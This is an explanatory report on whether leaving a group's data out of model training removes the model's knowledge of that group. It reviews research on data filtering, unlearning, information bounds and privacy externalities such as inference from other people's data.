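# Whether excluding a group's data from training removes a model's knowledge of the group

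## What exclusion means and what counts as knowledge about a group

Exclusion means leaving a defined group's data out of a model's training data before training begins. Developers do it for legal, safety and consent reasons. The model still learns from everyone else's data, so exclusion alone does not determine how much the trained model can state, infer or generate about the group.

Developers of text-to-image models, which turn written descriptions into pictures, may exclude children by filtering images of them out of the training set. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models can combine concepts learned separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may produce sexual images of children even if its training set contained none. To prevent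 this, Thorn, a child-safety organization, and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

Chatbot users can exclude their own conversations from training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train on new conversations from ChatGPT users who opt out, but it may train on an entire conversation if the user later rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company does not use conversations that users delete from its chatbot Claude in future training. Both rules apply to future training and do not cover models already in use.

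A news publisher can block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages into developers' datasets. If the block works, the developer trains without pages from that domain. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use the same example in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* to argue that pages that were never in the training data cannot have affected the model. This applies only to the domain's own pages, because copies of the articles on other sites may still be in the training data.

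### Why a model has no record to delete

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are close to random when training starts. To train a language model, a program takes a stretch of text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely, and repeats this across the whole dataset. Each document slightly changes many parameters, and later documents change the same ones again.

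A database administrator can delete the row that holds someone's phone number. As Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single training example in a model's parameters. A developer can, however, search and edit the training dataset much as one would a database, which makes it appealing to intervene before training. A trained model can still reproduce a record without storing it in a row. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

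Some terms follow from this. The *remaining data* is everything the model still trains on after exclusion. A *filtered model* and an *unfiltered model* are two models trained alike, one without the excluded data and one with it. *Unlearning* starts later, from a model that already exists, and changes it so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write the task as

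p_u = arg min D(p, p*)

Here p* is the output distribution of an ideal model, one retrained without the data in question, and D measures the distance between two distributions. The unlearning method searches the distributions p it can produce for the one closest to p*.

*Removal* ends the influence of particular data on a model's parameters, while *suppression* stops a model from outputting something, whatever its parameters hold. The usual standard for complete removal is retraining from scratch on only the remaining data. A filter that blocks a name in the output is suppression. Other methods are harder to classify. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, which runs the training step in reverse on the data to forget, as an attempt at removal, and training a model to reply "I don't know" as suppression. They also review findings that many methods that attempt removal may in practice only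 suppress.

### Data by a group, data about it and correlated data

Every exclusion needs a rule that defines which data counts as the group's *own data*. The publisher's rule covers what the publisher produced, the chat user's rule covers what passed through one account, and the rule for children covers any picture that shows a child, whoever took it.

Much of the information about a group falls outside such rules. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a chat in which Alice tells Bob something private. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves her secret in Bob's last reply. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves it in another one, where Bob passed it on and Alice took no part. An opt-out under Alice's account covers only the messages she wrote, not Bob's messages about her.

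Other data carries information about people without mentioning them. In their law review survey *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) explain that one person's privacy depends on what others disclose because of social ties, similarities and differences between people. An observer can learn about a woman from her family and friends. The observer can also infer a trait she never revealed from similar people whose trait is known, or notice how she differs from what is normal for others.

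*Correlated data* is remaining data that is not the group's own but carries information about it, such as Bob's messages or the records of strangers who resemble Alice. *Residue* is the group's own data that a filter missed. A better filter shrinks the residue but leaves correlated data in place. Even a small residue can give a model some knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 was trained on English documents with only occasional snippets of French, yet users could still get basic French out of it.

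### Four things a model may retain

*Individual knowledge* consists of facts about one identifiable person, such as Susan's phone number. A fact may appear word for word in the training data, or the model may infer it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, the training data states that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day, even if no text says so. The inference may be wrong, since Carlos might attend by video call. If the two statements are in separate training documents and neither is in the prompt, this is *out-of-context reasoning*.

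*Group knowledge* consists of regularities that hold across a group's members, such as how a six-year-old's proportions differ from an adult's or how a particular newspaper words its headlines. A model can have plenty of this knowledge without containing any facts about an individual child or article.

*Attribute inference* is working out an undisclosed trait of a person from other information about them. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model produces a correct guess about their health. Bogen and colleagues use this case to distinguish a model from its outputs, because the guess combined a pattern from the model's parameters with details about the person from the prompt. Attribute inference differs from *imputation*, which fills in an unknown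 trait from population statistics alone, without access to the model. If 70% of a district's adults have a certain condition, a clerk who writes "yes" beside every adult's name will be right 70% of the time without learning anything about any particular person.

A model can *depict or imitate* something without stating any facts about it. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. The dataset held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs that showed him. Bogen and colleagues print a recognizable Mickey that the model generated.

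An exclusion can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. For example, leaving out a user's chats may prevent the model from learning the user's phone number without changing its predictions about people of the same age in the same town.

### The information bound

Information theory gives a limit on what a model can retain, using mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains it with a game in which a player guesses the suit of a drawn playing card. Four equally likely suits amount to two bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Learning that the card is red leaves two suits and one bit of uncertainty, so color carries one bit of information about suit. Learning that the card is a seven does not reduce the uncertainty, because number and suit are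 independent. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two things are independent, meaning that learning one does not change the odds on the other.

Let F stand for the facts about the group, R for the remaining data and θ for the trained parameters. Then

I(F;θ) ≤ I(F;R)

In words, the parameters cannot carry more information about the group than the remaining data does. This is a case of the data processing inequality, and the proof that Chodrow gives is short. The information that R and θ jointly carry about F splits up in two ways, depending on which comes first:

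I(F;R) + I(F;θ|R) = I(F;θ) + I(F;R|θ)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The term I(F;θ|R) is zero because training computes θ from R and from random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the documents, that have nothing to do with the group. The last term cannot be negative. So I(F;θ) is at most I(F;R).

Exclusion therefore guarantees ignorance only if R is independent of F, which makes the right-hand side zero. Real groups rarely meet that condition. For example, Bob writes about Alice, and adults' faces bear some relation to children's. *LoTUS* (2025), which presents an unlearning method of the same name, distinguishes information specific to a subset of the data from the global information that a model has about that subset through the whole dataset. Excluding the subset from training guarantees only that the model cannot capture the specific information,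 and the model can still have the global information.

The bound is also only an upper limit. A model may discard most of what R contains about a group, so a link between R and F does not prove that the model has any knowledge of the group. Only tests on actual models can establish whether they have such knowledge.

R has to include everything that shaped the parameters, and developers seldom train every part of a model from scratch. Image models like those Creţu and colleagues study have a text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder, which translates between images and a compact code, and a network that produces the code from random noise. Standard practice is to train only the last of these from scratch and reuse the other two unchanged. The data used to train the reused parts also belongs to R, even if the new dataset excludes the group. The proof also fails if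 the group's data influences the model indirectly, for instance because a developer chooses between candidate models by testing them on it.

The bound on θ also does not limit a model's answers in the same way, because an answer depends on the prompt as well as the parameters. An answer can therefore contain at most the information in R and the prompt together. In the health example above, the user's prompt raised that limit.

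A further complication is that mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, an encrypted text carries as much information as the plain one, but *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out that decryption makes the content more usable to a human reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By that measure, computation can create information. The ceiling still holds, because training adds no facts about the group that R lacks. But training may combine hints that no human reader would ever have put together, so that a single question can bring out the result.

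### The share removed

Tests need a scale. For a given test of knowledge about the group, the *share removed* is the part of the unfiltered model's advantage over a no-knowledge baseline that exclusion takes away:

share removed = (unfiltered − filtered) / (unfiltered − baseline)

In an invented example, the unfiltered model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions about a group correctly, the filtered model answers 65%, and coin-flipping would get 50%. The share of above-chance accuracy removed is (80 − 65) / (80 − 50), or one half.

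Either comparison alone would mislead. The drop from 80% to 65% is half of the model's lead over a baseline of 50%, but all of its lead over a baseline of 65%. The filtered model's 15-point lead over chance shows that some knowledge remains, but not that exclusion removed any, because the unfiltered twin might also have scored 65%. Rathi and Radford made both comparisons, excluding medicine rather than a group of people. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, far below the unfiltered twin, so the share removed was close to one on those tests. They could not use the same tests on smaller models, because even the unfiltered versions were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect.

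The share of knowledge removed also depends on the baseline. If always giving the more common answer would score 60% in the invented case, the share removed rises from one half to three quarters. For questions about individuals, imputation is usually the fairer baseline, because a model that merely matches population statistics has shown no knowledge of the person. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same dataset can differ noticeably in their outputs, so a small gap between a single pair of twins is weak evidence.

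### Four views

People who work on exclusion hold roughly four views about how much it achieves. Some say it works, because a model trained without the data performs on the excluded subject much as if it knew nothing about it. Others say that other people's data still reveals information about the group, because it mentions the group, copies the group's data or resembles it. Still others accept that something remains but say it isn't the group's data, because general patterns learned from other people don't belong to anyone in the group. The rest argue for limits on outputs and uses, because harm comes from what a model produces and what people do with it, regardless of its training data.

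## The case that exclusion works

People who think exclusion works point out that training changes a model's parameters only in response to the training data, so a model cannot memorize a document that its developer left out. If someone's address appears only in one customer file, leaving out that file keeps the address out of the model. They also note that researchers treat retraining from scratch without the data as the standard for complete removal, and that an ability a model never learned is harder to restore than one that a developer later trained away.

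Retraining is too expensive for modern large language models, according to *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) and *Unlearning What Matters* (2026). A developer who excludes the data before the first training run gets the same result without retraining.

But the standard concerns the influence of particular data, and a model can meet it while still knowing something about the excluded subject. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a retrained model may give partly correct answers to questions about data it never saw. An unlearned model that refuses all such questions would score lower on a test of what it remembers, but it would be further from the standard.

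The claim about memorization is easiest to test on invented people. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models with one or eight billion parameters, and added texts, including made-up biographies, to the training data of one model in each pair. Each biography gives nine attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and a long identifier. The researchers randomly chose how often each biography appeared, from 0 to 256 times. With an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for an attacker who already had most of a biography to recover the rest almost every time. An attacker who had only the name did much worse.

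A model that never saw a biography has no source for the identifier in it, so exclusion works completely for that kind of fact. But the model could often guess the person's nationality from their name, because the researchers chose names to suit each person's nationality.

Information about real subjects appears in many more places than an invented biography does. The strongest evidence that exclusion works comes from attempts to leave an entire field out of the training data.

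### Leaving out medicine

Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether filtering training data could keep dangerous abilities out of a model. Only large models show such abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to produce models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

They compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops a whole page if a classifier, a small model that sorts text, labels it medical. A token filter drops only the medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of the page. The difference matters because medical information also appears in pages about other subjects. One of their examples is a passage on hydroponic farming that mentions foodborne illness. They tried two versions of the token filter. In one, the model could read the medical tokens as context but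 was not trained to predict them. The other, which they call removal, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. In tests on models of 521 million parameters, token filters reduced medical knowledge as much as document filters did, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a *compute slowdown*. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text, and it falls as developers spend more computing power on training. Take a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C, and let L be its loss on medical articles. Then find C₀(L), the amount of compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. The slowdown is

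S = C / C₀(L)

The largest models trained with document filtering predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. For token removal, the fraction was less than 1/7,000. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

The slowdown compares training compute rather than knowledge, so a 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss. If, hypothetically, ten times more compute lowered the loss by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 17% above the unfiltered twin's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one about 50% above it. The larger slowdown figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. The models span about a 100-fold range of training compute, so the unfiltered model that matches the filtered one would need less compute than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

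The other tests do not depend on this conversion. Besides the near-chance exam scores, the largest token-filtered models gave answers to consumers' health questions that another language model graded as about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect. Scores in biology fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change.

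To test how easily the knowledge comes back, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models (trained them further) on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered one. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. At the largest size, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, while the one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. So the argument that unlearned abilities return more easily than missing ones is strong for token removal but rather weak for document filtering, the coarser method and the one most developers could apply to a group of people.

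Even the token-filtered models retained some trace of medicine. A simple classifier using their internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's, but it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were separating familiar from unfamiliar text, which requires no medical knowledge.

The paper also identifies two weaknesses. The filter targets text containing medical knowledge, but text without any may still improve a model's medical ability. A much larger model might also learn the subject from the few medical samples the filter misses.

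### Leaving out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and studied biology with potential for serious misuse, a subject closer to the ones that worry developers. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, drawing the last 50 billion from a selection with more instructive and specialist text.

The filter starts with a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents that contain at least two of the terms go to a classifier, which evaluates their content. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much compute as training. The strictest filter skips the classifier and drops every document with at least two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the last. A weaker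 filter used the classifier in the last phase and removed 4.96% of documents there.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the usual four-option test of the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a topic, lowered scores further. In a separate test, the models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

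Filtering's clearest advantage was durability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the excluded subject, more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment, but they expect good training text on the subject to be harder to get.

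The same models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. Filtering had kept facts out of the parameters but left the models able to read and apply them. Circuit breaking impaired that ability, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

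Earlier experiments with filtering toxic text had gone less well, and sometimes left models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for propensities such as rudeness, which need no particular facts. In a later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering for propensities or niche scientific topics does not. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and leave open whether an unwanted ability can emerge from data that passes a filter.

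Filtering has nevertheless become a baseline for judging new methods. *DETER* (2026) uses it as the main comparison for a new technique, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the safeguard of choice for biological models.

### Leaving people out of pictures

*GLIDE* (2021) describes an early attempt to exclude all people from a model's training data. Before releasing a version of the GLIDE image model to the public, OpenAI removed pictures of people from a dataset of several hundred million images, so that users could not easily make fake photographs of anyone.

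The researchers labeled several thousand images by hand and trained a classifier on them, set to miss fewer than 1% of pictures with people. An early version missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and a more detailed image encoder fixed the cases they had seen. They then checked 1,024 more images and found no people among those the classifier had passed. A clean sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.3%, which could still leave hundreds of thousands of pictures of people in a dataset this large.

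Even so, the developers could not get the filtered model, which had 300 million parameters, to produce a recognizable person. This is good evidence that a broad enough exclusion can remove a model's ability to depict a group. The breadth helped because a filter for all people does not have to determine who someone is or how old they are, and it leaves no other people in the data from whom the model could learn what a human body looks like.

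The filter's breadth also weakened the model's other abilities. The developers trained another model of the same size on the full dataset, and it was much better at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog and a calculator. It also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol more faithfully, though the filter had targeted neither. The developers attributed these differences to the filtered model's smaller dataset.

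Two results show the limits of the exclusion. When the developers connected the filtered model to a public version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption and had learned from unfiltered images, the pair produced some recognizable facial expressions. The same CLIP did about as well with another public image model, so the pairing added little to what users could already do. The filtered model, which could not draw a girl, also drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". It had learned this association from pictures with no girls in them.

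### Deleting the documents behind a fact

Other researchers have deleted the documents related to individual facts and retrained a model without them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and searched a large web dataset for documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They grouped the questions by the number of matching documents and took 100 questions from each group. They then deleted all the documents matching those questions and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest.

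The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had many matching documents. On questions with few, deletion made little difference, because the original model rarely answered them correctly either. Deleting the matching documents for a few hundred questions removed about 30% of the dataset. Many of these deletions were probably unnecessary, because in a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, only a third of matching documents contained enough information to answer the question.

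In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) later tested how much a model can learn without such documents. They took saved early versions of the open OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters, and repeated a short stretch of training with altered data. They picked facts that the original model had first learned during that stretch. When they replaced the documents that mention both halves of a fact, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentions either half, 17% to 44% of the total, the models learned none of the facts.

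Some of what survived the narrower deletion may have come from earlier data the models had already trained on. Nadkarni and colleagues also mention chains of documents that link the two halves through a third thing. *DATE-LM* (2025) used a more targeted method. It planted false facts in training data, then removed the ten most influential examples for each entity and retrained. The false answers became less frequent.

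For general knowledge and science questions, where the facts don't always consist of two names, Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search to find relevant documents and replaced the best matches. This removed about 22% to 66% of the models' advantage over always giving the most common answer, depending on the model and the test. Even a search for the sources of a known set of answers missed much of what the models learned from.

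### From topics to people

Medicine and hazardous biology are well suited to exclusion because they have their own vocabulary, so two words from a list can be enough to flag a document, and few people write about them in passing. A population, such as children or people who have opted out of training, has no such vocabulary, and its members appear in recipes, court records, football reports and family blogs, often as "my son" or "the woman next door". A list of names would catch other people with the same names and miss anyone mentioned without a name. Neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a population, so their results don't show that doing so would work as well.

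For knowledge about individuals, the evidence favors exclusion where the sources are few and the developer can find them all. The ideal case is an identifier that appears in one set of records. A well-known person is closer to the subjects in the deletion experiments, where thorough exclusion meant losing a large part of the data. A person whom the web barely mentions may gain little from exclusion, because the model would probably have learned little about them anyway. Exclusion should therefore make the most difference for details that recur often enough for a model to memorize, but in few enough places for a developer to remove, such as a telephone number copied across a dozen directory sites.

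Durability also means less for facts about one person than for knowledge of a field. Restoring a filtered model's knowledge of a field takes a large body of specialist text, but a user can give it someone's address just by putting the address in the prompt, though a user who already has the address doesn't need to learn it from the model.

Broad exclusion may hurt larger models more. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of raw web text with five versions cleaned by standard quality filters. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text. Sufficiently large models even improved when the researchers added documents with shuffled words. Mohri and colleagues explain that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" side by side. The filters targeted quality, not topic,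 but the results suggest that large models lose more when data is discarded, and that they can learn from very poor traces of what a filter leaves behind.

There is less evidence on group knowledge, and it suggests that exclusion does not remove it. The pink toys came from a model trained without pictures of people. In another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, the models showed a gender bias when working out which of two professions a pronoun referred to. The researchers reduced the bias by swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mention those professions. These documents are about nurses or developers in general, so no man or woman would have removed them by opting out.

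Attribute inference depends on what a model can do with a prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still read and apply information in their prompts. Wei and colleagues offer some support for the view that exclusion works. They trained models on chat logs under invented usernames and tested whether the models could infer the kind of person behind each one. Given a username, the models did little better than guessing among ten descriptions, although they had memorized the chats. The best result in the reverse task, choosing the username that fits a description, was 34%, against 10% for guessing. Models of that size are poor at drawing conclusions about a person from scattered remarks in their training data, even when the remarks are the person's own.

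## The case that other people's data gives the group away

Critics of exclusion accept that it prevents memorization, but they doubt that this protects the group enough, because people who share their data also reveal things about people who don't. The argument is older than today's language models, and most of the evidence for it comes from research on shoppers, social networks and genetics. The researchers predicted things about people whose data they lacked or had deliberately hidden, much as a model might after an exclusion.

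### The tyranny of the minority

Privacy rules usually let people decide whether a company may use their data. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that this would fail even if everyone understood the choice, because each person's decision affects what a company can infer about others. If a few people disclose a trait, the company can learn which easily observed characteristics go with it, and then look for those characteristics in everyone else. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a minority's consent lets the company infer the trait in the majority, who may not have consented.

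The main example is the American retailer Target. Some customers revealed that they were pregnant by using its baby shower registry. Analysts identified the shopping habits that set these women apart and searched for similar purchases in other customers' records. Data from what must have been a tiny proportion of customers gave Target a rule it could apply to all of them, whether or not the women knew each other.

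The other customers had not disclosed their pregnancies, but Target still had their shopping records. To predict a pregnancy, Target needed details about the person as well as a general rule, as in Bogen and colleagues' health example.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's refusal protects that person less as the people who consent come closer to being a representative sample. Once the sample is representative, the company can observe and infer instead of asking. They conclude that consent should never have been the sole protection, not that it is useless.

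### Leaving out some members or all of them

How much the argument proves depends on who is missing from the data. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 have a trait that they keep private. A visible sign occurs in 60% of the people with the trait and 5% of the people without it. So 600 people have both the trait and the sign, and 450 have only the sign. For someone with the sign, the probability of having the trait is

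P(trait | sign) = 600 / (600 + 450) ≈ 57%

Imputation would put it at 10%. The table gives the same calculation after different exclusions.

| Who is left out | People left with sign and trait | People left with sign only | Probability of trait, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 30% of the town, at random | 420 | 315 | 57% |
| 80% of people with the trait, 10% of the others | 120 | 405 | 23% |
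| Everyone with the trait | 0 | 450 | 0% |

When 30% of people opt out at random, the rule stays the same and applies equally well to them and to everyone else. The standard error of the estimate rises only from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. In a country of a million people, even if 99% opted out at random, there would still be 10,000 people to learn from, as many as in the whole town.

People with something to hide may be more likely to opt out. In the table's third case this lowers the estimate to 23%, but the sign is still 12 times as common among people with the trait as among the others. Anyone who knows from another source that 10% of people have the trait can correct the estimate. Before taking the sign into account, the odds that someone has the trait are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 12 gives 12 to 9, or 57% again. The correction works because, in this example, people with the trait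 who have the sign are no more likely to opt out than those with the trait who don't.

If the developer leaves out everyone with the trait, no example connects the trait to the sign, so a model cannot learn the rule directly. It might still learn the rule from a document that states it. Without such a document, the model could learn from the remaining data that nobody has the trait, which would make it wrong about everyone the exclusion was meant to protect.

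Excluding some members of a group therefore differs from excluding the whole category. An opt-out for chat users excludes only some members, and unless nearly everyone opts out, the model can learn about people like them from those who stay. Keeping all children out of an image dataset is an attempt to exclude a whole category. This can remove group knowledge that individual opt-outs leave in place, but the developer has to know who belongs to the category. That is feasible when membership is visible. For a private trait such as sexual orientation, the developer would have to ask people about it or infer it, which is what the exclusion was supposed to prevent.

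### What a refusal is worth

Economists describe the same problem as an externality, a cost that one person's decision imposes on others. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a platform that buys personal data so that it can predict something about each user. They measure the loss of privacy as *leaked information*, the amount by which the shared data reduces the platform's error:

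leaked information about user i = σᵢ² − E[(Xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²]

Here Xᵢ is the characteristic the platform wants to predict, and x̂ᵢ is its best guess from all the data users have shared. The last term is the average squared error of that guess. The variance σᵢ² is the average squared error when nobody has shared any data.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a characteristic with variance 1, and the correlation between the two is ρ. Each person's data equals their characteristic plus random noise, also with variance 1. If only Alice shares her data, the leak about her, measured as the reduction in the variance of her characteristic, is 1/2. If only Bob shares his, the leak about Alice is ρ²/2. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.405, or 81% of what her own data would reveal. Once Bob has shared, Alice's data adds only about 0.22, so her refusal prevents less than half the leak it would have prevented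 if Bob had also refused.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any number of users in their model, the more other people share, the less one person's refusal protects. They also explain why people who care about privacy may still sell their data cheaply or give it away. If others have already revealed most of it, there is little left to protect. The market is efficient if the data of people who care a great deal about privacy is unrelated to anyone else's. If it is related, and these people value their privacy highly enough, the market is inefficient even when platforms compete.

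The effect depends on the square of the correlation, so it shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. With a correlation of 0.3, Bob's data leaks only 9% as much about Alice as her own would. One weakly correlated person reveals little about her, although many together may reveal a lot. The model also assumes that the platform already knows how users' characteristics are correlated. If people opt out at random, the platform could estimate these correlations from those who remain, but if a whole category is missing, it may have no data to estimate them from.

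As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary transform each user's data before the platform receives it, to remove its correlation with other people's data. Exclusion, by contrast, leaves the correlated data unchanged. The intermediary would need to know how everyone's data is related, which is hard with a few numbers per person and much harder with free text.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) argues that individual rights leave out such effects by design. She distinguishes a *vertical* relation, between a person and the company that collects their data, from a *horizontal* relation, between that person and others who share some relevant feature. Consent forms, opt-outs and deletion requests all concern the vertical relation.

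Her example is a hypothetical company that sells the police software for recognizing gang tattoos. In one version, the authorities photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody, and the software learns from the picture. The police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A right to refuse would probably protect both men, because Adam would use it. In the other version, Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts and labels the picture himself, hoping it will help identify other members. Nobody has wronged Adam, and a stronger right to refuse would change nothing, yet the police still detain Ben.

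Ben could exclude every photograph of himself without affecting the software. Viljoen stresses that Ben's interest in the data depends on how the police use it on him, not on whether it came from him, Adam or somebody else. Any one person's interest in a stranger's data may be weak, but the same link connects everyone who shares the feature. She concludes that decisions about such data should be collective and democratic.

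### Shadow profiles

A *shadow profile* is a set of facts or inferences that an online service could hold about someone who never provided them and may not have an account. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) recount in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* that a Facebook bug in 2013 drew attention to the practice. The company had apparently been storing people's phone numbers and email addresses from contact lists that other users had uploaded.

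Sarigol and colleagues used data from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, to test how much a service could infer. The Internet Archive had saved Friendster's public pages before it shut down. The researchers used 3.4 million public profiles from the network's early years, with 11 million friendships between them, and tried to predict users' sexual orientation. They labeled each user's orientation based on the user's gender and the genders the user had expressed romantic interest in.

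They first simulated users who keep their orientation to themselves. Of about a million users who had stated a romantic interest, they kept the profiles of a random share visible, from 10% to 90%, and hid the rest. They left all friendships in place. A classifier learned from the visible users and then predicted the orientation of the hidden ones from features of their friends, their friends' friends and one step further. To score it they used Cohen's kappa:

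κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. It rose as more users disclosed their orientation, with an average slope of 0.12, so an increase in disclosure from 10% to 90% added about 0.1. The slope was twice as steep for gay men. Once about 30% of users had disclosed, which users they were made little difference, as one would expect when people opt out at random.

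Next, Sarigol and colleagues simulated people without an account. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could treat the first 10%, 20% and so on as members and everyone who joined later as outsiders. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members, chosen at random, had uploaded their contact lists, and discarded the other members' links to outsiders. They trained the classifier only on members and gave it no information about an outsider except who their contacts were. Its predictions improved as the network grew, with a slope of 0.12 when half the members shared their contacts and 0.16 when 90% did.

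*Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017), a later study of the same network, also predicted relationship status. It found that the size of the network matters more when members are more willing to share their contacts, and vice versa. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) had already used members' contacts to predict which non-members knew each other.

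Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, then tested the idea on a network still in use. They guessed where people lived from the locations of friends who had joined Twitter earlier and used its mobile app, which gave the company access to their contacts. Their method needed no training because it chose the most common city among those friends. The median error was 69 kilometers, and 32% of the guesses were the right city. When they used the same number of random users instead of friends, the median error was 6,309 kilometers and almost no guesses were the right city. Errors were smaller for people with more such friends, though the relationship was weak.

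Everyone these researchers treated as an outsider on Friendster or Twitter later joined, which let the researchers check the answers. But the results may not hold for people who never join, because they may have fewer friends on the network or differ more from the friends they have there.

### Predicting people from their contacts

A text-based study comes closer to what a language model learns. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) collected the tweets of 927 people and of the 15 accounts each person mentioned most. They estimated how well an ideal predictor could guess a person's next word from that person's earlier tweets or from their contacts' tweets. At each point in a person's text, their method measures how long a run of words has already appeared in the earlier tweets. Longer matches mean the text is more predictable.

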